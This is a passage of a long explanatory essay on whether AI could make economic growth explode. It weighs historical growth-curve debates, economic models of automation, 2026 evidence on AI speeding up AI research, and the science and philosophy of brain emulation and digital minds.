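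The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Garfinkel about much else, worked out how much the evidence for accelerating growth can depend on the estimate of the world's population at the time of Christ. If the population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the time of Christ is too low, and the population only doubled in the following 1,500 years, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would give about a hundredfold increase, which is quite believable. A large enough error in the Roman-era estimate could therefore make growth appear to speed up when it didn't.

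Garfinkel accepts that growth rose greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but disputes that this continued a trend thousands of years old. He argues that a single step up from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well, and that most economic historians seem to describe it that way. Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade made wages in England unusually high. High wages gave employers a strong reason to invent labour-saving machines, and they had cheap coal to run them. Once this had begun, growth could lead to further growth and spread to other countries.

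Britain is a difficult case for the theory that more people means more ideas. China had about thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced in the early modern period, yet historians usually think it made little technological progress while Britain was industrialising. Roodman answers that economists use "technology" to mean anything that affects how much a society gets from its resources, including laws and customs, and a larger population may try out more of those too. This broad definition makes the theory harder to refute, but it doesn't explain why Britain industrialised first.

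### The argument over curves

Christiano agreed that the population figures from the time of Christ to 1500 were too noisy to show much. He thought that discarding them should leave people close to what they already believed, and he argued that steady acceleration was the better starting point because it is simpler. A curve like von Foerster's needs a starting size, a rate and a value for B, while three separate eras of exponential growth need at least a starting size and a rate for each. A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit a wider range of data, including data that are wrong.

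He also said that Garfinkel applied a double standard, because the belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions comes partly from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. The data are better from 1500 onward, and they show growth rising in a way that three constant rates fit badly.

Garfinkel replied that potatoes and maize from the Americas had caused much of the population surge after 1500. This one-off event hides any underlying pattern. He also didn't expect the transition to an industrial economy to follow a neat curve. Farmers who depended on muscle, firewood and animals faced limits that coal removed, so it would surprise him if one equation with a few fixed numbers described both kinds of economy.

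The case for preferring simple curves seems weaker here than in physics. Christiano is right that a complicated model needs more evidence. But an earlier simple equation for population fitted two thousand years of estimates to within about 7 percent, then failed because families began having fewer children.

Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer claimed. Roodman objected that the important question was whether B is above zero, because any positive value leads to a singularity. He thought a paper that rejects only B = 1 should have been called "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?"

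Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that B probably lies between −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes both Kremer's value of 1 and von Foerster's value, but it includes zero, which means steady growth, and 0.4, which means a singularity. He conceded that he had mixed the two questions in a way that could mislead readers and had never stated exactly what would count as confirmation. He put little weight on the estimate in either direction because the data were so poor.

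The exchange brought Garfinkel and Roodman closer to agreement. Garfinkel called the two accounts "at least comparably plausible" and said he didn't hold the view firmly. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. But he pointed out that growth in episodes doesn't rule out another acceleration, since Hanson's account is built from episodes and ends with an economy that doubles every few weeks. Garfinkel agreed, and thought that if growth has jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump at some point are probably better than even.

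### Why no date follows

The fitted models have produced many dates for infinite output or population, or for the next change of growth mode.

| Calculation | Date |
|---|---|
| Hanson's best-fitting smooth curve | 2004 |
| Von Foerster's equation | 2026 |
| The same equation with a different exponent | about 2100 |
| Roodman's median, starting from 10,000 BC | 1527 |
| Roodman's median, starting from 2019 | 2047 |
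| Hanson's next mode, three-mode version | 1976 or 1996 |
| Hanson's next mode, four-mode version | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |

Several of these dates have passed without an explosion. The rest depend on choices the data don't determine, such as which equation to use and which year to start from.

Instead of fitting curves, we could count how often growth has accelerated. It has done so twice in 12,000 years, with farming and with industry, which would put the chance of another acceleration by 2100 at about 1 percent. But the economy now changes far more in a century than it used to in a millennium, so Christiano prefers to measure time in doublings of output. By Roodman's figures, world output has doubled about fifteen and a half times since 10,000 BC. If it grows by 2.5 percent a year, it will double between two and three more times by 2100. At the past rate of two accelerations per fifteen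 and a half doublings, the chance of another by then is about 30 percent.

Neither figure deserves much trust, because both rest on two events, and Garfinkel's critics and supporters don't agree on whether these were separate. Christiano summarizes what history implies about another acceleration soon as "maybe, maybe not", and he considers even this a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. The higher figure makes sense only if the size of the economy drives acceleration, as it would if more output still led to more minds finding more ideas. More output no longer leads to more births, so the case for 30 percent rather than 1 percent depends on whether it can lead to more machines that find ideas.

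## Whether AI could make growth accelerate again

Machines that could do research would restart the feedback loop between ideas and growth, because a richer economy could again support more minds to produce ideas. Roodman's curve can't show when this will happen, since it describes growth only while the loop is running.

### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person walks in and two identical people walk out, with the same skills and memories. People can make as many copies as they can pay for. Copies of a great biologist could run all the experiments she has no time for, and some could take up physics or computer science.

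In his worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of output a year. Making one more copy of a person takes 10 units. The 100 people also have five ideas a year, which together raise everyone's productivity by 5 percent. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total. If the number of ideas stays proportional to the number of people, output reaches about 600 in the tenth year and 6,400 in the fifteenth, when it is nearly doubling every year. Without the Duplicator, the original 100 people would produce 198 units in the fifteenth year.

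The Duplicator represents digital people or advanced AI. A program that could do a scientist's work would have much the same effect, whether or not it was conscious, because anyone with another computer could run another copy.

In the example, the thousandth idea is as easy to find as the first. Karnofsky acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong, and that progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

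### When growth speeds up and when it fades

A simple version of the equation economists use for this is

growth rate of technology = k·R / A^h

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology, k is a constant and h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the next doubling takes 2^h times as much research. In the table, the first doubling takes 20 years.

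| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Next three doublings if research effort stays fixed | Next three doublings if research effort doubles with technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30, 45 and 68 years | 15, 11 and 8 years |
| 2 times | 40, 80 and 160 years | 20, 20 and 20 years |
| 3 times | 60, 180 and 540 years | 30, 45 and 68 years |

With a fixed number of researchers, growth fades in every row of the table. If better technology makes it possible to fund more researchers, growth can speed up, hold steady or fade, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

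The real figures look worse than any of these. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use an estimate from Bloom and colleagues which implies that each doubling of American productivity takes about nine times as much research as the last. They still find that growth would speed up if AI could replace workers throughout the economy, because some of the output could then be used to build more machine workers for factories, offices and laboratories. If doubling the number of machines doubled output, the economy could keep growing just by building more of them, and each new idea would raise its growth rate.

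In practice, land or energy might run short, so doubling the machines might not double output. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines raised output by about 60 percent. In today's economy, where people do most of the work, it would raise output by only roughly a quarter, so growth isn't speeding up. The argument therefore depends on AI and robots that can do nearly all kinds of work.

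### What the growth models imply

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated an 80 percent chance that by 2100 AI would make the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Her colleague Davidson (2021) concluded in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that economics gave no good reason to dismiss such a forecast.

Part of his case is the long record of accelerating growth. He also took models that economists had designed to explain the steady growth of the last century and changed one assumption, so that capital could replace labour very effectively. The modified models typically produced explosive growth too. This is stronger support than the curves fitted to ancient data, because it doesn't depend on estimates of how many people lived in 10,000 BC.

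Davidson also reports a survey in which every economist thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey included growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention AI. He takes the economists' view seriously, but suspects that a longer record would have changed some answers. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. He also found stagnation highly plausible.

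Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, later reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. In one of the arguments for it, they estimate that hardware that matches the computing done by a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If that hardware could do an average worker's job, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year just by adding AI workers, without any new ideas.

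This result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the hardware would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Falling hardware prices could make up the difference in about eight years if they kept halving every two and a half. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the robots that AI would need to lay bricks or care for patients.

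Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", but warn against high confidence in the figure because it depends on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They also give the same odds for explosive growth if AGI arrives this century. Both statements can be right only if AGI is almost certain to arrive by 2100. If AGI had an 80 percent chance of arriving, for example, the overall chance of explosive growth would be 40 percent. Open Philanthropy paid for their review and employed Davidson, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

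Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of the nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Several unlikely obstacles can still add up to a large risk. If five of them each had a 15 percent chance of preventing it, and the chances were independent, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are related, because very capable AI would help people get around most of them, and this lowers the combined risk.

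Regulation is one of the more serious obstacles to AI accelerating growth. From the 1780s Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers carried both abroad, and Parliament abandoned the bans in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu infer from this that rules would probably delay a very profitable technology but not stop it. The inference is weaker for AI if the largest systems need huge data centres, which are harder to hide than blueprints.

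### Ninety percent of the work

The most important economic objection is that output is limited by the tasks machines can't do. Suppose a crew of ten workers builds one house at a time, and each worker does a different job alone for a month, so a house takes ten months. If machines then do nine of the jobs instantly and for free, plastering still takes a month, so the crew builds ten times as many houses as before. If the other nine workers learn to plaster, and ten plasterers are ten times as fast as one, each house takes three days and output is a hundred times what it was at the start.

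But suppose the ten trades had been working on ten houses at once, like workers on an assembly line, and finishing one house a month. If nine of the trades then take no time, output doesn't change, because the plasterer still needs a month for each house. Even if all ten workers take up plastering, output rises only tenfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula that covers both cases once workers have moved. Output rises by a factor of

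f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where f is the share of tasks that machines can't do, and ρ measures how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. With f at 0.1, the factor is 100 when ρ is −1, as for the houses built one at a time. It approaches 10 as ρ becomes very negative, as on the assembly line. They consider values between about −1.2 and −0.14 plausible, but these come from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. How easily one task replaces another could be quite different.

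The speed of automation matters as much as the size of the gain. A hundredfold rise over about eighteen years would mean growth of 30 percent a year, but over eighty years it would mean only 6 percent. A tenfold rise over eighty years would mean about 3 percent a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

Once the nine trades are free, only faster plastering can raise output further. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a growth model that this kind of bottleneck can limit growth even when nearly every task is automated. Charles Jones has since returned to the subject in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He and Christopher Tonetti find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that automation speeds up growth, but only gradually, because output still depends on its "weak links", the tasks that people do.

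Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the remaining tasks become more valuable as the others get cheaper. In the example, plasterers end up doing all the paid work, so anyone who can automate plastering will make a fortune. If companies automated the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared. This is a good reply if machines can eventually do everything, but it fails if people insist on human teachers and therapists, just as they still pay to watch human chess players who would lose to a computer. Erdil and Besiroglu guess, without any measurements, that such preferences cover 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks.

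### Nordhaus looks for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2017) searched American data for signs that computers were about to make growth take off. He defined a singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, this can happen only if computers and software can easily replace the other things production needs, such as labour and materials. In one simulation where they can, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. If they can't, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy, because people still need things, such as food, that computers can't produce.

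| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | The evidence was ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | It did, but would not reach the critical level until about 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly |
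| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of capital | They did, but the critical level was more than a century away |
| Industries that use computers show gains missed in the official figures | No broad gains appeared |

Nordhaus also checked whether spending was shifting towards the products that were getting cheaper fastest. If it were, the fast-improving industries would come to dominate consumption and total growth would rise. American data going back to 1929 showed a slight shift away from those products.

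Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near", and his tests showed that decades of rapid progress in computing had not sped up growth. The tests are less informative about the future, because the data end around 2015, before today's language models, and the estimates that the singularity is at least a century away extend slow trends in a straight line. Nordhaus calls this extrapolation a primitive exercise. It would give the wrong date if AI began to replace kinds of work that earlier computers couldn't do.

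In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will keep improving itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses humans. He argues that good ideas get harder to find and that some steps in research will hold up the rest. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than computing power, as in chess, where exponential growth in computing has brought only steady gains in playing strength. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its best-known defenders, including Bostrom, haven't supplied it.

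Much of the economic case still holds. Even AI workers no cleverer than the average person could make growth explosive if they were cheap and numerous enough. If new ideas become harder to find, whether that stops the feedback loop depends on how fast research effort grows, and economists have now tried to measure this for AI research.

### Whether the loop is running in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI systems already speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate on its own, without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Their test multiplies three numbers:

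- how much algorithms improve, in percent, when research effort rises by 1 percent (about 1)
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable (unknown)
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve (about 6.5)

Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1, so the unknown number must be greater than about 0.15. The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than the version before it.

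To estimate the actual effect, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped programmers. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have been about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

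The conclusion is less secure than those figures suggest. The 15 percent threshold assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, but the paper also cites an estimate that they cut it to a tenth. Changing only that assumption lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. Two of the team, writing for METR (2026), a group that assesses the risks of advanced AI, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

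Several signs suggest that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures all come from companies that sell AI, and the last two measure how much they use it. Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up progress, as the small rise in software releases shows.

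Anthropic's own claims about the overall pace are more modest. *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing over a growing share of development to AI, but that AI can't yet design its own successor without people and may never do so. In its September 2026 system card, a safety report on a new model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, though a smaller speed-up could still be under way.

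The loop could also run for a while and then stall. OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs, much of it experiments, so AI-generated ideas might have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some gains are tightly limited: a program that already uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its speed. A thousand researchers also can't always work in parallel, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a paper by Phil Trammell on this limit, which could delay a singularity even after AI takes over research. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that more AI agents will bring more repetition and waste, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

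AI research might also accelerate without speeding up growth in most of the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It may take much longer to learn to run a hospital. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

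### Which observations would count

Rapid AI progress isn't enough to show that the loop is running, because companies have also been buying far more chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue over a series of systems.

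| What to observe | Evidence for acceleration | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research with staff and chips held constant | Progress speeds up with each new model | Progress slows when companies stop adding chips |
| A series of AI systems | Each makes the next one easier to improve | One burst of gains ends at a task AI can't do |
| Work outside computing | Medicine, construction and robotics speed up too | Gains remain in programming and mathematics |
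| National accounts | Productivity growth and capital's share of income both climb quickly | Growth stays near its usual rate for many years after AI can do most jobs |

Both sides expect slow growth while people still do most of the work, so the timing of the last observation matters. If AI and robots could do nearly every job cheaply and growth was still 2 or 3 percent a decade later, that would be strong evidence against an explosion.

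The first observation could come much sooner, but it depends on figures that AI companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that these companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. They ask the companies to publish that figure, along with the amount of computing used to train each new model and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

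## Digital minds: an argument from possibility more than from trend

Economists can roughly measure past growth and argue about how it will continue, but forecasters have no comparable record for digital minds, because nobody has made a series of gradually better copies of a mind. People who expect digital minds argue instead that brains are physical systems, that computers can model physical systems, and that the tools for scanning brains and running models keep improving.

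### The argument premise by premise

The argument for a digital copy of a human being depends on at least six claims, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain does depends only on physical processes | Partly empirical, partly philosophical | In a survey that Karnofsky cites, 56.5 percent of philosophers accepted that the mind is physical |
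| A computer can reproduce those processes closely enough to behave as the person would | Empirical | Nobody has shown that it is impossible, or done it for any animal |
| Scientists can measure everything that matters in a particular brain | Empirical | Nobody knows yet which details matter |
| Computers will be powerful and cheap enough | Timing | Possibly true already, depending on the detail required |
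| The rest of the work will be finished by 2100 | Timing | Depends heavily on whether AI speeds up science |
| The copy would be conscious | Philosophical | Disputed |

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that the hard part is observing what a brain does in enough detail, and that existing hardware could already run the result. He relies on a report whose best guess is that matching a brain's behaviour takes 10^15 operations a second. When he wrote, a computer with a tenth of that power cost about $10,000. The report's high estimate is ten million times its best guess, and a computer that powerful would have cost about a trillion dollars.

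The tools for recording and mapping brains do have measured trends. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that recordings of brain activity capture about a hundred times as much data per second as in 2008. The cost of tracing one neuron and its connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. This trend helps predict when people could afford to map a larger brain, but not whether they could build a working mind from the map.

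### Reasoning from an assumed technology

*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* takes most of these premises for granted. Karnofsky assumes that digital people exist, are conscious and have rights, then asks how the world would change. Besides the economic effects of copying workers, he expects much better social science. Someone who wondered whether meditation would help her could make a copy of herself, let it meditate for several years at high speed, and ask how it went. Researchers today can't make such a clean comparison, because people who meditate differ from others in many ways.

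Digital people would also depend completely on whoever controlled their virtual surroundings. The controller could abolish hunger and disease, or could experiment on people and force them to work. A dictator could program the surroundings to reset to an earlier state whenever he was about to lose power. Karnofsky thinks a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that its first rules might determine which.

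Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a world in far more detail, applying ordinary economics to a society full of emulated humans, or "ems". His 1994 article *If Uploads Come First* had sketched the idea and predicted that cheap copying would lower wages. If an emulated programmer costs $10 a day to run and earns $300, companies can profit by running more copies, and competition will push the wage down towards $10. Total wealth rises because there are so many more workers, but a biological programmer can't live on the new wage. Hanson also expected that the minds that multiplied fastest would be those that valued life even when it was hard and short. He thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to try to delay them.

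This kind of reasoning can show what follows from an assumption. Anyone who expects cheap copies of skilled workers and wages that stay high has to explain what would limit the copying. But the reasoning can't make the assumption more likely, since the argument about wages would be just as valid if emulation were impossible. Its conclusions also depend on what the writer holds fixed. Hanson assumed in his article that uploads would come before human-level AI, but AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so the opposite order now looks more likely. Karnofsky calls the book fascinating but often too specific, and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to be much like the one it describes.

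### From a fly's brain to a human's

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. An AI trained on someone's diary is a simulation, and might imitate her style very well. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

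Emulating a particular brain starts with a connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. Researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed the map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, roughly ten times as many connections as in the fly's brain.

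The table shows how much larger the remaining tasks are. The volume ratios come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 139,255 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Neurons, compared with the fly | 1 | 500 times | 620,000 times |
| Brain volume, compared with the fly | 1 | 10,000 times | 30 million times |
| Largest detailed map | whole brain | about 0.2 percent | less than 0.0001 percent |
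| Storage for images of the whole brain | already mapped | about 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |

An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The human map is also much less finished than the fly's. It covers about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The estimated cost of mapping a brain's connections is falling quickly. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion, on top of $200 million to $300 million for the images. He now thinks the whole job could take five years and cost $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue until ordinary light can show its connections, colour each neuron differently, and leave most of the checking to AI. At the price per neuron implied by the $100 million estimate,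 a human connectome would cost about $120 billion.

Scanning a human brain would take roughly 900,000 years on a single microscope with today's best tissue-swelling method, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Faster optics could reduce this to about 16,000 years. At that speed, 1,600 microscopes could finish in a decade, and they would cost $400 million if each cost $250,000. But nobody has yet combined the faster optics with the tissue preparation that makes connections between neurons visible.

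Computing looks like a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 300,000 and 4 million operations a second, depending on whether it is modelled as a single point or as five compartments. They put the memory needed at 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons needed no more than this, simulating a human brain would take between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations a second. It would also take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, about as much as 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips hold. A model that followed individual molecules would need far more computing power and memory.

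A team at Fudan University has simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed, as Schons describes in his essay for Asimov Press. The team had no human connectome, so it guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a more detailed simulation of mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, though nobody has mapped more than a small part of that cortex. These projects show that computers can run models of this size, but not that the models work like the brains they represent.

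### Why a wiring diagram is not a working brain

Many large brain models treat a neuron as a point that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total, which decays over time, passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and signals from two other neurons arrive together. The first adds 6. If the second subtracts 4, the total is 2 and the neuron stays silent. If the second subtracts only 0.5, the total is 5.5 and the neuron fires. A wiring map would show the same two connections in either case. The size and number of the contacts give clues to their strength, but most maps contain little about the molecules that determine it. A map made from a dead brain also can't show how the connections change as the animal learns.

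The worm *C. elegans* shows how much a wiring diagram can leave out. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, has produced a virtual worm that crawls but doesn't yet learn. Another team stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths predicted from the wiring. Neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they aren't connected to.

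Modellers could fill the gaps with recordings of living brains, but nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with every signal visible. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon do this for a mammal. They suggest using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to larger brains. Nobody yet knows whether rules learned from flies and fish would apply to people.

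Still, wiring contains a lot of information. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from its connectome, using very simple neurons. When they simulated sugar signals in its taste neurons, the activity that spread through the model matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that larger brains should tolerate errors even better, since they depend less on any single neuron and already work despite constant noise. Another replies that a tiny amount of LSD changes a person's experience enormously. A model of a brain may work despite millions of small, unrelated errors, yet fail if it makes the same error in every neuron.

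### The flies of 2026

In March 2026 the head of the company Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), virtual sugar or dust activated sensory neurons in Shiu's model, which ran for 15 milliseconds. The program then read a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and passed instructions such as "turn" or "groom" to a virtual body. Software trained to imitate real flies moved the legs, and the cycle began again.

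*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short list of rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's model had none of them. Eon had acknowledged that it chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and that its fly doesn't prove wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

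Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington released a sharper test. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the group connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body and trained the link between them until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so the walking must have come from the training rather than from anything in the worm's brain. Shiu, who now works for Eon, conceded that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

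Later work in 2026 dealt with some of these problems. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) includes the nerve cord and leaves out the training, so the model's behavior depends more on the wiring. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes survive when engineered parts move the body, but coordination still needs stand-ins. Computing power no longer limits these models, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single chip.

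*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Schons thinks readers of his essay may live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. Fly researchers had generally thought that emulating even a fly was decades away. Outsiders will need an agreed test to tell whether an emulation has succeeded, but a researcher interviewed by MIT's McGovern Institute said scientists have no consensus on what counts as "good enough".

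### AI systems that might be minds

An AI system could have experiences of its own without being built from a brain scan or resembling any particular brain. Its builders wouldn't have to wait for neuroscience, so this could happen much sooner, but it would be harder to recognise. Engineers can measure whether an AI writes better programs than the last one, but they have no accepted way to measure whether it feels anything.

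Caviola and Saad's respondents gave digital minds a 65 percent chance of existing by 2100. *Can artificial intelligence be conscious*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports a 50 percent chance by 2050. Most of the 65 percent therefore falls within about 25 years. Such an early date is hard to justify for copied human brains, given the state of the fly models, so the respondents were probably thinking mainly of AI systems. If so, their forecast is weak evidence that anyone will upload a person.

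Karnofsky also relies on AI, but in a different way. He expects digital people within decades because he thinks AI could do the neuroscience. AI would help with tracing neurons and writing models, though someone would still have to measure living brains. On this path, AI able to do most scientific work would exist before the first digital person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. If so, Hanson's companies would have no reason to employ copied humans, though people might still want copies of themselves for other reasons.

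### Whether a program could feel anything

Karnofsky argues that a detailed enough copy of a person would be conscious. He imagines replacing one of his neurons with an electronic device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so that he behaves as before. He then imagines replacing the rest one at a time. If he noticed his experience fading, he could say so, but the devices send the same signals as the neurons, so he would say only what he would have said anyway. He concludes that nothing would fade, and that the same would be true if the devices were replaced by software on a computer.

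The argument shows that he could never report a loss, but not that there would be no loss, unless a change in experience must always be able to affect behaviour. Robert Long, in *Digital people*, raises a biological objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Neurons influence one another through detailed chemistry as well as electrical signals. Perhaps only a living cell could do everything a neuron does, in which case the replacement Karnofsky imagines could never happen.

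Programmers could simulate the chemistry too, with more computing power. That might be enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour, but it wouldn't settle whether the simulation was conscious. People who think consciousness depends on biology expect a simulated brain to lack it, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Those who think consciousness consists in processing information compare the simulated brain to a simulated calculator, which really does add. Rejecting physicalism doesn't settle the question either. *Can artificial intelligence be conscious* mentions Brian Cutter, a Catholic philosopher who believes that the mind is more than physical and that advanced AIs could have souls.

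Karnofsky also points out that his digital copy would insist it was conscious, by the same reasoning he uses. Coming from an emulation, this claim is fairly good evidence of consciousness, because the same internal causes would produce the words. It is much weaker evidence coming from a language model, which learned how people talk about consciousness from their writing. The first digital minds seem likely to be more like language models than emulations, so their claims to feel something would be harder to trust.

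### What would change without consciousness

Many of Karnofsky's predictions, including the economic effects of copying workers, don't require digital people to feel anything. Copies could run faster than people if the hardware allowed it, although the Fudan simulation suggests the first ones might be very slow. Wages could fall as they do in Hanson's account, because employers pay for work whether or not the worker feels anything. Computers can also run in places where people can't breathe, which would make space easier to settle.

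Copies would still be useful to social scientists, since a copy that behaved exactly like the original person would show what that person would do after five years of meditation. The copies would also still believe they were conscious, and might campaign for rights or try to make their laws permanent. Karnofsky expects their numbers and productivity to let them determine what life is like for biological humans.

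Whether such a future would be good depends most on whether the copies are conscious. If they feel nothing, a billion of them living in comfort would add nothing to the world's happiness, and deleting them would harm only the people who wanted them. If they do feel, a company that ran enough copies in bad conditions could cause more suffering in an afternoon than any employer in history has caused.

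## Space settlement: a trend that stalled and a trend that resumed

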